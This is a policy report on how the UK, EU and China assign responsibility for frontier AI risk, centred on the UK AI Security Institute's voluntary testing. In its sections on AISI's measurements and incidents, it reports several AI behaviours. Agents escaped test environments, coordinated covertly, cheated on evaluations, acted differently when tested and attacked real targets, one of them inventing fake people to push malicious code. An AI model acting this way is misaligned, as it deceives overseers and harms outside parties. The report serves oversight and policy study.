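# How the UK, the EU and China assign government responsibility for frontier AI risk

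## What it means for a government to own a risk from frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can do many different tasks, from writing software to answering questions in biology, and companies build them into many products. The same abilities can do harm on a large scale, so governments have had to decide which public body deals with the danger. The UK relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models but has no legal powers. The European Union relies on an enforcement office inside its executive, the European Commission. China relies on several ministries and Communist Party bodies that take political direction from the same leaders.

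Three kinds of risk test these arrangements. One is misuse, in which somebody uses a model to attack computer systems or develop a weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written by an international group of more than 100 experts, found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It also noted that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

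Another is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities to cause it. Events in the summer of 2026 made the possibility less remote. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament, Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), described a series of incidents with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. In one, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels that their operators had not intended. All the incidents happened in testing or development, and Narayan thought that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly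 have prevented them. They fall well short of full loss of control. But AISI itself was among the organisations that reported such an incident, which weakens the case for relying on testing alone to contain the risk.

A model can also simply fail, and if banks, hospitals and government offices all use services that run on it, the fault reaches all of them at once. The best precedent is the outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update from one security company crashed computers around the world. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK Government drew on that outage when it added "digital resilience failure" to its list of national risks.

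The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm that could follow from the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues use the same term for the effects of wide adoption, such as those on jobs, but only the EU's meaning has legal consequences.

### Risk owners and the five tasks

A risk owner is the public body that people expect to act on a risk and can blame if it does not. Without the prospect of blame, the body would have little reason to act quickly. It also needs the power to act, or it would be blamed for failures it could not prevent.

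The idea of owning a risk comes from everyday administration. In Britain the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, designates a "lead government department" for each serious national risk, under a system set out in the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*. Departments then divide the work further. In a parliamentary answer, *Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs*, the minister Emma Hardy (2026) said that the environment department has a designated official in charge of each national risk it owns, while the secretary of state and the senior officials who account for the department's spending are ultimately responsible.

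British ministers have used the same language about AI for some time. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer on behalf of the science department, Saqib Bhatti (2024) told Parliament that a central unit kept an AI risk register and identified "relevant risk owners across government". The plural "owners" suggests that the government already planned to spread AI risks among many departments.

Owning a risk from start to finish involves five tasks. Civil nuclear power is a useful example because the British state has assigned responsibility for each one.

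| Task | What it involves | Who does it for a civil nuclear site in Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risk | Working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be | The energy department |
| Setting rules | Telling companies what they must and must not do | The Office for Nuclear Regulation, through conditions in each site licence |
| Compelling companies | Making a company obey, hand over information or stop | The Office for Nuclear Regulation |
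| Responding to incidents | Taking charge while harm is under way, and of the repair afterwards | The energy department; the environment department leads the clean-up outside the site in England |
| Answering for the result | Explaining what happened, to the public or to superiors, and taking the blame | The energy secretary, before Parliament |

The Office for Nuclear Regulation has the power to compel. Its *Licence condition handbook* (2017) lists 36 conditions, including one on "shutdown of specified operations" that lets the regulator order an operator to stop a plant or a process. The energy secretary has the duty to answer, because an agreement between the energy department and the regulator makes the secretary accountable to Parliament for the whole regulatory framework, including emergency preparedness. Since August 2026 the department has also handled the regulator's grant funding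 and made appointments to its board. But according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Working with government*, only the regulator has the legal authority to take regulatory decisions, so a minister who wants more reactors cannot also rule that a particular reactor is safe.

As the table shows, one body can own a risk without doing everything itself. The lead can also pass from one department to another. When a large flood hits England, the environment department leads the emergency response, and the department for housing and communities leads the recovery. The UK Government says explicitly that a lead department does not take sole responsibility for a risk. The lead department's job includes finding the other bodies that have to help and making sure that each knows its part.

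AI fits this system imperfectly. The UK Government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term pressure like climate change, and assesses it by a different method from sudden emergencies. It asks the owners of other risks to show how AI makes those risks worse. This works fairly well for misuse, because a cyber attack that uses AI falls under the existing cyber attack risk, which already has an owner. It is much less clear which owner's existing risk would cover a loss of control over AI.

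### Four ways a gap arises

An ownership gap is a risk for which at least one of the five tasks has no body able and obliged to do it. Gaps arise in four ways, and each has a plausible example from AI:

1. Nobody has the job. A model copies itself onto rented servers in several countries, and no government has told any of its bodies to find the copies and shut them down.
2. Several bodies share a task and none of them decides. A model helps criminals to break into hospitals, and the health ministry, the cyber agency and the AI testers each expect one of the others to order the developer to switch it off.
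3. A body has the job without the power or capacity to do it. Government testers find that a model gives real help with making a pathogen, but they cannot stop the company from releasing it.
4. The case lies outside the body's legal reach. An army's AI system goes wrong, and the regulator with the best engineers works under a law that leaves out military uses.

Government responsibility can also be unclear for risks other than AI. English towns could reduce flooding with drainage that lets rain soak into the ground, but the government has not brought into force the part of the law that would assign responsibility for it. The Institution of Civil Engineers, in *Improving England flood resilience*, expects the use of such drainage to stay inconsistent until somebody has clear responsibility and funding for it.

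These four problems need different remedies. A prime minister can quickly name a responsible body, and can settle a dispute between two departments almost as fast. Britain has a standing rule for this: if it is unclear who should lead in an emergency, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on the choice and coordinates the response until there is a lead. Legal power takes longer because a legislature has to grant it. Capacity requires money and people whom AI companies also want to hire. Legal reach may depend on other countries. The danger is that a government names an owner when the problem is a lack of power, capacity or reach, and the named body still cannot do the work.

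*The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK Government's guidance for all departments, does not mention AI, but one of its principles is to place responsibility for managing risks with "those best able to control them". For frontier AI, those are the developers, who have the model, the computers it runs on and most of the people who understand it. A government that owns the risk therefore spends much of its effort getting a company to act, and the government's ability to do that depends on the country's constitution.

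### Who answers to whom

In Britain a minister, usually a secretary of state, heads each department. Officials answer to the minister, who answers to Parliament for the department's work through written statements, replies to members' questions and appearances before committees. Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke about AI on 30 November 2026 at one such hearing, before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the other House of Commons committees. Parliament can put heavy pressure on a minister, but a minister can give orders to a company only where Parliament has passed a law that allows it. AISI has no such law behind it, unlike the nuclear regulator.

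The EU has 27 member states, which have handed some powers to common institutions and kept others. The European Commission proposes EU laws and enforces some of them itself. Its members answer to the European Parliament, which can vote the whole Commission out. EU agencies, such as the cybersecurity agency ENISA, are separate bodies with narrower jobs, and many mainly advise and coordinate. National regulators do much of the everyday enforcement of EU law, and the member states remain responsible for their armies, police and national security.

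The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the Commission and not a separate agency, so the Commission itself fines the makers of those models. The EU's data protection law, by contrast, depends on national authorities in all 27 countries. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) argues that this fragmentation has slowed data protection enforcement and that the central arrangement for AI avoids it.

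China's government is the State Council, which is led by the premier and includes the ministries. Commissions of the Communist Party rank above the ministries, and top leaders use them to set the direction for fields such as cyberspace or science. Real political power lies with the Party, according to *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy. The Party exercises this power through reporting lines and its own committees inside state bodies. Ministries and bodies of similar rank issue almost all the regulations on AI, and the leaders above them give political direction and approval. Some bodies belong to both the Party and the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, is also the office of a party commission chaired by Cai Qi, chief of staff to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

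Chinese officials therefore answer to their superiors in the Party. This form of accountability may be harsher than questioning by a parliamentary committee, but outsiders can see little of it. Sheehan reports that the leadership gave the job of coordinating AI policy to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body, without making this public, and cautions that parts of the picture are informed speculation.

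### Where responsibility sits in December 2026

In July 2026 the government decided to break up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, as the UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes* records. The UK Government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* places AISI in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new unit that combines the prime minister's office with the core of the Cabinet Office. Burnham has since announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI is now much closer to the centre of government, but it has gained no powers of its own. Many descriptions of the British arrangement are out of date and still place AISI in the science department. AISI's own website does so in the footer of the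 page with de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which the institute's directors briefed Burnham on the growing risks at the end of November.

The EU's AI Office has had legal powers over the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, although a few months earlier Christoph considered it badly understaffed for the task. In China, the CAC writes and enforces most of the binding rules, the NDRC coordinates, and the industry and science ministries provide technical support and long-range advice.

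Most frontier developers are American, and this affects Britain and the EU more than how they organise their own governments, because they need a foreign company to give them access before they can assess its model. Britain asks companies for that access. In late November Burnham telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (a London laboratory with an American owner), pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research, and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation. The EU can use its market as leverage. Of the five signatories Christoph names to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI), only Mistral is European. Meta had not signed by May 2026. The AI Act also binds companies that don't sign the code, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which for Google's parent company would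 exceed 9 billion euros. A company can still keep a model out of Europe, but that would not stop an attacker elsewhere from using it against a European hospital.

China mostly regulates its own companies. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have their staff and main business in the country, so the CAC can require registration and tests before a model reaches the public. Sheehan notes that the CAC used this power to control political content for most of its history as an AI regulator, and turned to dangers such as cyber attacks and loss of control only in about the last two years.

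## How the UK AI Security Institute tests models without legal powers

### From a taskforce to a security institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team that the British government set up in 2023 under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. That November, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The government wanted people skilled enough to work at an AI company to examine the companies' models for the state. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before their release. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced plans for an office in San Francisco, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

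Peter Kyle, then science secretary, changed the name to the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out its new focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other parts of the science department were dealing with these, and that AISI was to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the public could download them.

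The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. Kyle said at the time that the work would stay the same, and Hogarth, still the institute's chair, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. Loss of control also stayed in the remit. The examples in the announcement were all of people misusing AI, but Kyle also warned in his letter of risks from the models themselves. AISI kept some research that fits awkwardly under "security", too. It surveyed 2,028 people in the UK and found that a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and in 2026 it studied how the wording of a question affects a chatbot's tendency to flatter. The clearest loss was work on bias, which is now another body's responsibility.

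### One evaluation from start to finish

AISI worked with OpenAI in the summer of 2025 under a voluntary agreement. No British law requires companies to sign one. OpenAI describes the work in some detail in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), where it counts itself among the first companies to sign such agreements with AISI and with CAISI, the American testing body. AISI has since announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

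The company then has to give AISI more access than an ordinary customer, who can only send requests to the finished product. From May 2025 OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that check for dangerous requests. OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could keep attacking. Anthropic did much the same before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company shared early versions of its classifiers, which are filters that detect attempts to get round a model's rules, and the scores they produced.

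AISI chooses its tests according to the risk. It measures a model's scientific knowledge with question sets that a computer marks. It puts agents into a "cyber range", a simulated network that they must break into step by step. To test safeguards, its experts pose as attackers and look for a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many kinds of forbidden request. In some studies, AISI compares people who have a model's help with people who have only the internet. It normally runs each task ten times per model, because a model can succeed at one attempt and fail at the next.

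AISI tells the company about problems during testing. AISI's and OpenAI's teams met roughly once a week. AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. This continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI decided how to respond to each one, changing the product in some cases and retraining its classifiers in others. After government testers found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that single attack.

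AISI shared its results mainly inside government and with the companies until December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In November 2026 it warned ministers that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

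Finally, the company decides whether to release the model, and AISI does not pass or fail it. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the findings as helping companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions".

None of these steps depends on a law about AI:

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The company agrees to testing | Goodwill |
| The company gives access to the model and its safeguards | Goodwill, except that AISI needs no special access to a model that anyone can download |
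| AISI runs the tests | Ministers' ordinary authority to employ experts and fund research |
| The company fixes what AISI finds | Goodwill |
| AISI reports to ministers | Ministers' ordinary authority over their officials |
| The company releases the model or holds it back | The company's own choice |

### What AISI has measured

Many of the public numbers come from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. The institute has posted newer results on its blog in 2026.

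In cyber security, AISI grades tasks by the experience a human would need to do them. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9 percent of apprentice-level tasks. Two years later, the best models completed half of them on average, and one had completed some expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years' experience. AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can finish alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two models it covered, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well ahead of both trends.

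Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that the faster estimate assumes a model succeeds 80 percent of the time and can process at most 2.5 million tokens, or fragments of text. AISI calls the set of tasks narrow, and experts estimated how long the tasks take humans, so the direction of the trend is more certain than the exact doubling time.

Results from the cyber ranges also show models improving. In 2025 AISI published results for the first three of nine stages in one simulated attack. Models were getting better at the easiest of the three but still mostly failed the other two. By the spring of 2026 GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In the summer of 2026 AISI found that recent downloadable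 models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

For biology, AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions and gave them to people with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 38 percent. The best models scored up to 60 percent higher, or about 61 percent. Because answering questions is different from doing laboratory work, AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI checked some of the plans in a laboratory. It has also said that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but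 it is holding most of those results for later publication.

Models still had clear limits in 2025 and struggled, for example, to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish. In October 2026, AISI examined removing dangerous data before training as a possible defence for downloadable protein models. The method worked and did little damage to useful abilities, but further training might undo it.

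By December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for the safeguards of every system it had tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat one leading model's protections against biological misuse, using a trick that was already public, but another model took more than seven hours and a new attack. The two models were released six months apart. Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas, and AISI often found it much easier to get models to comply with other dangerous requests. It found almost no correlation between a model's capability, as measured by a standard science test, and its resistance to attack. It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into safeguards. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours an expert needs may soon be a poor measure of safety.

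Autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without help, matters most for loss of control. In late 2023, models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour, but by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40 percent of the time. AISI also built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. On 11 of them, the best success rate rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent in the summer of 2025. The leading models were good at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computers, and weaker at the later ones, such as keeping a copy running.

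A model could also deliberately do badly on a test to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests. It found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, although a few detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. AISI accepts that the monitor could miss better-hidden cases. By July 2026 AISI had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

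Some of the evidence on autonomy came from a test that went wrong. That same month, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

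AISI had left the agents connected to the internet with the companies' cyber filters off, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. The 10 runs in 122 are therefore weak evidence of how often agents carry out unauthorised attacks in ordinary use. But some agents did so even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. In AISI's follow-up simulations in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

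### Staff, money and computing power

AISI now has over a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan (2026) in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. That is about three times as many as in the spring of 2024.

The Budget of 28 October 2026 gave AISI another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists three other security items: £165 million to detect and counter biological threats, £70 million for a centre that looks for cyber weaknesses in infrastructure, and £60 million for AI-based cyber defence. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the Budget provided £500 million for testing AI and for cyber defence, including the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) gives a total of more than £700 million, which includes support for British technology firms. AISI's £120 million is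 about a quarter of the smaller total and a sixth of the larger.

The £120 million is additional funding, so it does not show AISI's full annual budget or how much computing power the institute can use. In 2026 AISI found that agents solved harder tasks when it let them use more computing power, and that this also changed how fast frontier progress appeared to be. Two weeks of work on the software around one model also raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, partly because it gives them less computing power than they could use. It also often lacks permission to fine-tune a model, that is, to train it further for a particular task, as a determined attacker might. More money would help AISI provide more computing power, but only the companies can give it permission to fine-tune their models.

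### Links with the security agencies

AISI has three main security partners. It has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, on how defenders can use advanced AI and how to report flaws in AI safeguards. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research body, helps AISI assess scientific abilities that could have both peaceful and military uses. AISI has also run a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, since 2025, and one of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. AISI also works with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and what the government calls the national security community.

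These links give AISI expertise that it would struggle to hire, and give the agencies early knowledge of what new models can do. The government has confirmed that AISI's findings reach national security partners, but has not said which findings or what anyone did about them. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tests, and the *Trends Report* does not name the models or companies behind its results.

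Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen would also help someone make one. Withholding the companies' names is harder to defend on those grounds. AISI knows which recent models can be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, but the companies' customers cannot learn this from the report, and neither can members of Parliament who want to question a minister about it.

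### Can trust replace legal power?

Supporters of voluntary access argue that companies show more to testers they trust than they would to an inspector. The work with OpenAI and Anthropic partly supports this. A law could force a company to hand over a model, but it would be harder to compel weekly meetings, custom test versions and engineers who volunteer their concerns. Anthropic told government testers about weaknesses it had already found, so they did not have to search blindly, and the two sides were in contact every day during critical phases. By the end of the 2025 work with OpenAI, AISI judged that the company's full set of safeguards was substantially stronger, and that anybody trying to build a new universal attack would probably trigger enough warnings to get banned.

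Most of this evidence comes from two companies that had good reason to present the arrangement favourably. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but this evidence covers only companies that agreed to cooperate. Companies can also trust a regulator that has legal powers. The nuclear regulator, for example, can order an operator to stop a plant, and it still deals with operators every day.

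The objection is that a company can refuse to be tested, or accept the test and ignore the result. A company that refuses breaks no law, and AISI would have to wait until the model was on sale and then test it like any other customer. Refusal is less of an obstacle for downloadable models, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3, which AISI and its American counterpart examined in July 2026. But once such a model is public, a warning comes too late to stop criminals from getting it.

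Partial refusal is harder to see than outright refusal. A company can agree to testing but withhold fine-tuning access, or share a model too late for a thorough test. AISI has no right to demand more, and it may lose the access it has if it complains publicly. This gives it a reason to be tactful, whether or not that has ever changed what it published.

AISI's own results also suggest that advice has a limited effect. Companies have released models whose safeguards AISI could defeat. That may be reasonable, since no company has built a safeguard that AISI could not break, and seven hours of expert work is a real barrier to most criminals. Releasing a model whose safeguards can be defeated with a well-known trick is much harder to excuse. AISI can describe the problem to the company and offer to help, but if the company would rather spend the money elsewhere, no British body can use AISI's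 findings to order it to fix or withdraw the model.

The July 2026 incident complicates the argument from trust. Anthropic and OpenAI let AISI run their models with the cyber filters off because they trusted it to do so safely, and AISI then failed to watch the agents closely enough. It stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI has since promised tighter control of internet access and monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and it planned an outside review by METR, an independent testing organisation. Legal power over companies would not have prevented the mistake, but it would have made AISI's access afterwards less dependent on the two companies' goodwill.

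## Who in the British government answers for AI risk

When AISI finds a dangerous weakness and the company does nothing about it, ministers have to decide what to do. On paper, officials work out which minister is responsible by listing risks in registers and assigning each one an owner. The system for AI was less than three years old when Burnham broke up the department that ran it.

### Two registers

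The National Risk Register is the government's public list of the most serious emergencies that could plausibly hit the country. The science department introduced a separate AI Risk Register in 2023. Lord Vallance, then a minister in that department, told Parliament in December 2024 that this register covers individual AI risks to national security, the economy and society. The Central AI Risk Function, a team of policy officials and AI experts, kept it up to date.

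The team also looked for departments to take responsibility for AI risks. Bhatti said in 2024 that other departments and regulators would deal with the AI risks in their own fields. This suits a risk such as AI-assisted fraud, which police and financial regulators already handle. The science department would take on "cross-cutting mitigations", meaning measures that reduce several risks at once. But neither minister told Parliament which department was responsible for which risk, and in late 2024 the government was still considering how to involve the public. If only officials know which department is responsible for a risk, nobody outside government can blame that department for neglecting it.

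In February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control. Dan Jarvis, then a minister there, did not answer yes or no. He said that the 2025 edition called AI a chronic risk, that a separate analysis of chronic risks covered it, and that the science department's AI register included loss-of-control scenarios. Another question that month was whether departments shared a definition of loss of control. Narayan, then a junior science minister, replied in March that models might behave in unintended ways, that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously, and that AISI was doing research.

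The choice of register matters because scenarios in the National Risk Register guide emergency planning, as Jarvis noted. The government does not write emergency scenarios for chronic risks, so a council or electricity company that plans from the public register has no loss-of-control emergency to rehearse. There was a reasonable case for this in February, because nobody could put a sensible probability on losing control of an AI system and planners have limited time. That case weakened over the summer, when agents broke out of test environments.

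It is also unclear who keeps the AI register now. The UK Government fact sheet on the July reorganisation does not mention the register or the Central AI Risk Function, and neither do the minister's October statement to Parliament or the prime minister's November announcement on AI. As of December 2026, an MP with a question about the register would have to guess which minister to ask. The Cabinet Office most likely keeps it, because it took over AI strategy and already runs the system of lead departments. If so, it alone could now decide whether to move loss of control onto the public list.

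### The July 2026 reorganisation

Burnham became prime minister in July and announced the changes on the 22nd. Rishi Sunak had created the science department only three years earlier. Burnham divided its work among three parts of government:

- The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, AISI and the use of AI in the public sector.
- The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took online safety, disinformation, telecoms and the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's online services and includes its AI incubator.
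- The renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took science and innovation.

The business department also gained the Investment Security Unit, which administers the law that lets ministers block or attach conditions to takeovers that threaten national security. The law gives the British government one of its few legal powers over AI companies, although it covers who owns a company and not what the company releases. Burnham therefore moved the unit out of the Cabinet Office in the same reorganisation that brought AI in.

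A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government leads on overall strategy. The July fact sheet described its purpose entirely in terms of growth, prosperity and better public services. By October, Narayan (2026) had told Parliament, in the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the Taskforce was also leading the work on resilience to AI's risks, was chaired by Vallance and reported directly to the prime minister. Vallance had resigned as science minister for personal reasons during the July reshuffle, according to Penketh, who covers policy for BCS, the professional body for computing.

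A prime ministerial adviser on AI was also supposed to support the Taskforce. Jade Leung was both that adviser and AISI's chief technology officer, so one person linked the prime minister to the people who test the models. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser "in due course" (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

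Narayan, now minister for AI, attends Cabinet and works in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. The rank is minister of state, one below the secretaries of state who run departments. Narayan can therefore argue for AI safety at the Cabinet table but heads neither department. The resulting lines of responsibility look like this:

| Matter | Who handles it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
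| Testing frontier models | AISI, in the Cabinet Office | The AI minister, and ultimately the prime minister |
| Overall AI strategy | The AI Taskforce | The prime minister |
| Online safety and disinformation | The digital and culture department | The culture secretary |
| Science, innovation and the screening of takeovers | The business department | The business secretary |
| The national plan for cyber security | Several departments, with technical advice from the National Cyber Security Centre | The security minister |
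| The AI Risk Register | Not announced | Not announced |

A single case can involve most of these responsibilities. Suppose a model helps criminals spread convincing fake warnings about the water supply while they attack the water companies' computers. AISI would know most about the model, the culture secretary would answer for the disinformation, and the security minister would answer for the wider cyber plan. The prime minister could tell them to work together, but none of them could order the developer to withdraw the model.

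### The argument over moving AI to the centre

The sharpest criticism came from the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how the state works. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop calls the break-up a mistake. Restructuring can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new computer systems, salary adjustments and lost working time, and the science department had only just recovered from being set up. That department could also consider AI together with other new technologies and the state's digital strategy. The AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments, and the Government Digital Service is in neither.

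Dunlop also doubts that the centre of government is a better place to get things done, because the Government Digital Service struggled to modernise the state when it was in the Cabinet Office. This is good evidence about persuading hospitals and tax offices to adopt new software, but weaker evidence about responding to a dangerous model, which requires making several departments act quickly and getting a foreign company to cooperate.

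The centre of government has advantages for that job. The Cabinet Office already advises on who should lead in an emergency, and a science secretary could not have given orders to the interior or health ministries. Dunlop concedes that the science department lacked clout across government at first, but thinks the remedy was to give it stronger backing. Bill Mitchell, a BCS fellow whom Penketh quotes, welcomed a Cabinet-level minister for AI as overdue but warned of disruption to AI governance.

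AISI's access to models is a better test than these general arguments. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models. The talks included a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland and meetings at the United Nations in New York. Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A prime minister's backing probably helps in such talks. It is a little alarming that Britain had to negotiate to keep access that it treats as the foundation of its AI security.

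The move has a drawback that Dunlop does not discuss. Burnham now answers for both the growth that AI is supposed to bring and the danger it poses. The science department had the same conflict of interest, but a prime minister could overrule a science secretary who gave growth too much weight. Nobody in government can overrule the prime minister, and AI has no independent regulator like the one for nuclear power.

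### AISI's letter and the Cabinet committee

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter. The next day Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee and had it published. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, had asked him how Britain would protect itself from AI systems that advance faster than anyone can make them safe. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

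In the first passage Burnham read out, the directors wrote that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build better AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In the second passage, they said they were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

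Burnham made stronger claims than the passages he quoted. The Straits Times attributed to the letter the claim that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", but in Byrne's transcript those words are Burnham's own comment between the two quotations. Burnham also spoke of a dangerous "tipping point". The most alarming phrases in the news reports should not count as AISI's findings, though a prime minister may reasonably sound more urgent than a team of scientists.

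The letter is the best evidence so far for having AISI close to the prime minister. AISI's directors warned Burnham on a Sunday, and Parliament and the public heard the warning on the Monday. Under the old arrangement, it would normally have gone through the science secretary. But disclosure depended on Burnham, who chose to read the letter out and could have kept it private. AISI has no legal duty to report to Parliament and no protected right to publish a warning that ministers dislike.

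At the same hearing, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office says the committee's purpose is to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, but does not list its other members.

A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers who decide on behalf of the whole Cabinet. Every minister must publicly support its decisions or resign. The AI committee could therefore assign responsibility for loss-of-control risk, settle a dispute between two departments over who handles an incident, or agree what an AI bill should contain. It could also support AISI's funding requests, though the Treasury would still have considerable influence over them. These decisions would close gaps that exist because no one is responsible for a task or because several bodies share it.

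The committee cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release, because ministers gain no legal powers by meeting as a committee. Its discussions will be secret. If it decides against making safety tests compulsory, Parliament may learn only that the government has no plans to legislate, and not which minister objected or why.

### How Parliament questions AISI

Parliament can hold AISI to account only if its members can question it, and in the summer of 2026 one committee struggled to arrange a meeting. In July, the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI while gathering evidence for an inquiry into AI and work. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne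 called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament", asked for a reply within about a week and copied in Narayan.

AISI gave evidence on 13 October, roughly three months after the first request. Parliament's summer break and AISI's change of department may explain part of the delay, and there is no sign in the letter that AISI refused to come. Still, the chair of a Commons committee should not have had to complain in writing to get a usable date from a body of more than a hundred people.

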